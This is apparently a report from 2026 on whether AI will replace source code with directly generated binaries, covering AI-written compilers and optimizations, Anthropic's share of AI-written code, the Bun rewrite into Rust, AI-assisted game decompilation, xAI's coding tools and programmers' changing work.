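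One task involved a program that shifts the number 4 (100 in binary) right by x places and keeps only the last digit. The result is 1 when x is 2 and 0 otherwise, so the compiler can replace both operations with a check that x equals 2. The human developer's fix also covered other powers of two and numbers such as 15 (1111 in binary), but a fix from OpenAI's Codex agent missed numbers like 15. The agents' most common failure was to solve the example in the report but not the broader problem.

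The researchers created up to 1,000 variations for each task to check that each fix preserved the program's behavior and didn't slow it down. With three tries per task, GPT-5.4 produced a fix that passed these checks on 79% of tasks. Models matched the human fix much less often. Gemini 3 Flash did best, with 42% of tasks when given three tries and 28% of single attempts. The speed figures are estimates from a tool that predicts how long code will take to run, not timings of real programs.

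Sometimes an agent did better than the human. In one case, a program added eight copies of a single bit and kept only the last binary digit of the total. The total is always 0 or 8, so that digit is always 0. The agent's version of LLVM reduced the calculation to 0, while the human's left several instructions. The existing test rejected the agent's answer because its text didn't match the expected output. Xu and colleagues submitted the improvement to LLVM, whose developers accepted it, so ordinary compilation with LLVM now uses it.

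### A compiler written by AI

In February 2026, the month of Musk's prediction, the Anthropic researcher Carlini reported in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a C compiler in two weeks without internet access. The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 and produced about 100,000 lines of Rust. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel for x86, ARM and RISC-V, as well as the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites.

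The agents worked without direct supervision, but Carlini put a lot of effort into the tests that guided them. When all 16 got stuck on the same faults while compiling the Linux kernel, he used GCC, an established compiler, to help locate the faults. GCC compiled most of the kernel's files and Claude's compiler compiled the rest. If the kernel then failed, the fault was probably in one of the files Claude's compiler had compiled, so different agents could look for different faults.

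The new compiler still needed GCC in other ways. Its own assembler and linker had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's tools for the demonstration. It also relied on GCC for the 16-bit code that starts Linux on an x86 PC, because the code it generated was more than 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. By the end, new features and fixes frequently broke working features.

Claude's compiler also produced slow code. Even with every optimization on, its output was less efficient than GCC's with every optimization off. GCC's -O3 setting made the SuperCoder evaluation programs 2.65 times faster on average than no optimization. If that ratio held for other software, programs from Claude's compiler would take more than two and a half times as long to run as the same programs compiled with GCC at -O3.

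In Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler*, a compiler specialist found the code surprisingly well organized, and searches for some of its comments found no matches in existing compilers. But the compiler accepted many programs that a C compiler should reject, such as ones that do arithmetic on a whole record instead of a number. It also contained code for a standard optimization that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but tests showed that the optimization never happened. Chris Lattner, who created LLVM, was generally impressed by the compiler, according to Willison (2026).

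The project is strong evidence that AI can build complicated software, but it does little to support Musk's prediction that AI will write binaries directly, because the agents wrote readable source code and used it to build another compiler. That compiler was far less efficient than GCC, though this result reflects what one model could do in February, and later models may do better. The project also fits Glauber Costa's economic argument, since anyone can reuse the finished compiler without paying for more tokens.

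## How AI coding tools were used in 2026

By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at some leading AI companies, and it was writing source code rather than binaries. One large AI-written project switched languages partly to get a stricter compiler.

### How much code AI wrote

Some programmers had stopped typing code before Musk made his prediction. Fortune (2026) reported in late January that Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, hadn't written any code for more than two months and said he didn't "even make small edits by hand". Claude wrote all the code in the 22 pull requests he shipped one day and the 27 he shipped the day before. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's source code that other people can check before accepting.

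Cherny said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the code across Anthropic, but the company's own count was lower. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before Claude Code's release in February 2025. That count covers only production code. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more when scripts and experiments are included. People didn't write all of the remaining code, because conventional code generators produced some of it and Anthropic's records miss some of Claude's work.

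In its October filing to go public, Anthropic said Claude had written over 90% of its code contributions in September. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution. It could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, so a different way of counting may explain some of the apparent rise since May.

The amount of code also grew. The typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. According to the filing, the average in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If "typical" means the median, the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a few engineers running huge projects could raise the average without changing the median much.

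More code doesn't mean proportionally more useful work. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, as they would without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

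Activity grew sharply in 2026 on GitHub, the website where most of the world's software projects keep their source code. Anthropic reports that GitHub received about a billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in all of 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, about 14 times the 2025 rate. Coding agents can make many small commits, so this doesn't mean that people got 14 times as much software. But it does show that AI was greatly increasing the use of tools built around source code. That use would presumably have fallen if people were abandoning source code.

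### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, originally wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. This led to recurring bugs, such as the program using memory it had already given back. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes before the program can run. In May 2026 Sumner used Claude to translate all 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a process he describes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

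Sumner, who works at Anthropic, estimates that a small team would have needed a full year to translate the code from Zig to Rust by hand. He did it in 11 days with about 50 automated workflows, each of which had Claude write code, review it and fix it in a loop. He first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. When he first ran it on all the files, copies of Claude began undoing each other's work within about two minutes, so he forbade certain commands. The work then went too slowly, so he split it among 64 copies of Claude running at once. At its peak, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines per minute.

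None of this code worked at first. Claude fixed the errors the compiler reported, got the main commands running, and then worked through Bun's existing tests, which contain about a million checks. The tests were written in a third language, TypeScript, so they also worked on the new version.

The change added more than a million lines. At two seconds per line, one person would need about 14 forty-hour weeks to read them all. Sumner instead monitored the workflows, read their output for problems, and changed the instructions when something went wrong. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the changes but not the reasoning of the copy that wrote the code, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong.

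In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection, which the library would do a moment later. Rust automatically released the connection's memory before then, so the library would have kept using that memory and then released it a second time. Rust's compiler didn't catch the bug, but a copy of Claude found it while reviewing the source. Readable code was therefore useful even to an AI reviewer.

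The rewritten Bun soon reached users. In July, Willison searched the Claude Code program on his computer for readable text and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which showed that the program included the new version.

OpenAI also describes a large project that began with no human-written code. Three engineers directed the company's coding agent, Codex, for five months, and the project reached about a million lines, including tools and documentation. Codex also wrote the initial instructions for how agents should work on the project.

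In the Bun and OpenAI projects, people could direct the work without writing most of the code, which partly matches Musk's prediction. But in both projects AI produced source code, and Bun still needed Rust's compiler to turn that code into a binary. Sumner wanted his team to be able to maintain the new code, so he had Claude keep its structure close to that of the old code.

### Turning games back into source code

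When Musk made his prediction, hobbyists were using AI to decompile old video games, turning their binaries back into source code. With the source code, they can move the games to new machines, modify them, or look for glitches that help players finish faster. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports that decompiling a moderately sized game used to take years, even with several active contributors.

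The strictest version is matching decompilation, in which the new source code must compile to the same machine code as the original game. This suits a coding agent well because it can write C, compile it with the right compiler, compare the bytes with the game's, and revise the C until they match.

A match doesn't recover everything the original programmers wrote. The four bytes for adding two numbers, 8D 04 37 C3, contain no variable names, so source code that returns `price + tax` would compile to the same bytes as code that returns `a + b`. An AI can guess good names from the rest of the program, but comparing the bytes can't show whether the guesses are right.

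In October, decomp.dev, a site that tracked decompilation projects, announced that it was shutting down. Rétrologie's *decomp.dev, qui suit les décompilations, ferme son index* specifies that it was closing its public index. Its administrator, Encounter, said recent models were much better at following complex directions and writing natural code. But people were also using AI to finish other people's projects without contributing to them, and to rush out barely functional versions of games. Encounter said AI had broken the community side of decompilation. In November, McClure (2026) reported in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI* that some decompilation communities had given up altogether.

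This weakens the objection that nobody could read the binaries in Musk's proposal, because AI could translate them when needed. But games are an easier case because a compiler made the original binary, so some source code will reproduce it. If an AI wrote the binary directly, there might be no C program that compiles to the same bytes. An agent could still write C that behaved the same way, but it would have to check this with tests or proofs, which is much harder than comparing bytes.

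The hobbyists also wanted source code because they planned to work with it. If people routinely had to decompile an AI's binaries before changing them, it would be simpler for the AI to write source code in the first place.

### xAI's own coding tools

Musk's company, xAI, had trouble keeping up with ordinary AI coding, let alone replacing it. By March, Musk was admitting that Grok trailed its rivals in coding. The state-of-the-art Grok coding model he had promised was due in about two months, and he gave mid-2026 as the new target. In April there were reports that xAI's staff preferred rival tools.

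In July xAI released the source code of its coding tool, Grok Build. This public product was still conventional software, though the company could have been experimenting internally with generating binaries directly.

The $60 billion purchase of Cursor, a popular AI coding tool, followed in August. Musk reportedly said that xAI had "fallen behind". The purchase could help it catch up, but the February promise had already gone unmet.

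The purchase is also somewhat at odds with Musk's post that same month, in which he said source code was about to become like assembly. Cursor is a tool for working on source code, and $60 billion is a lot to pay for one whose main purpose might disappear by December. Still, its customers, staff and data could be valuable even if Musk is right.

### What programmers still did

Besides writing code, programming requires someone to decide what the software should do and whether the result is good enough. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it.

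In a study of Claude Code sessions, people in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers. The study counted a session as successful if the person got what they wanted and there was evidence of it, such as passing tests. This similar success rate is some of the best evidence for the loose reading of Musk's claim, that people will no longer need to code. But people with more expertise in the area they were working on succeeded more often and got more work out of Claude per instruction. The sessions also came only from people who had chosen to use Claude Code, and they probably picked tasks they thought it could do.

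Reviewing code became a bigger part of a programmer's job. Anthropic says that its engineers increasingly direct and review Claude's work, and that human review has become a bottleneck. If a change takes eight hours to write and two to review, having AI write it instantly makes the whole process only five times faster, because the review still takes two hours.

Companies therefore have a strong reason to hand code review over to AI too. At Anthropic, a copy of Claude now checks every proposed change before it is merged. The company estimates that this check would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. That is impressive, since skilled engineers had missed those bugs, but the automated reviewer would still have missed about two thirds.

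Anthropic still wants people to be able to understand the code. It defines good code partly as code that another engineer can understand and build on, and many of its staff thought Claude's code was about as good as human code by May. Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes an updated filing in which the company said it didn't expect to be able to let Claude safely build successive generations of leading models entirely on its own, without meaningful human oversight or understanding.

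The available employment figures show a much smaller change than the figures for AI-written code. Live in the Future's *Claude Writes 80% of Anthropic's Code*, citing the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, reports that 2.37 million Americans worked in software development and computer design in May 2026, about 4% below a peak of 2.48 million. This number probably covers an industry rather than an occupation, in which case it includes accountants and salespeople at software firms but leaves out programmers at banks and hospitals.

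We can't tell from the total how much of the fall was due to AI. Companies also cut jobs when borrowing gets more expensive or they have hired too many people, and demand for software can grow when it gets cheaper.
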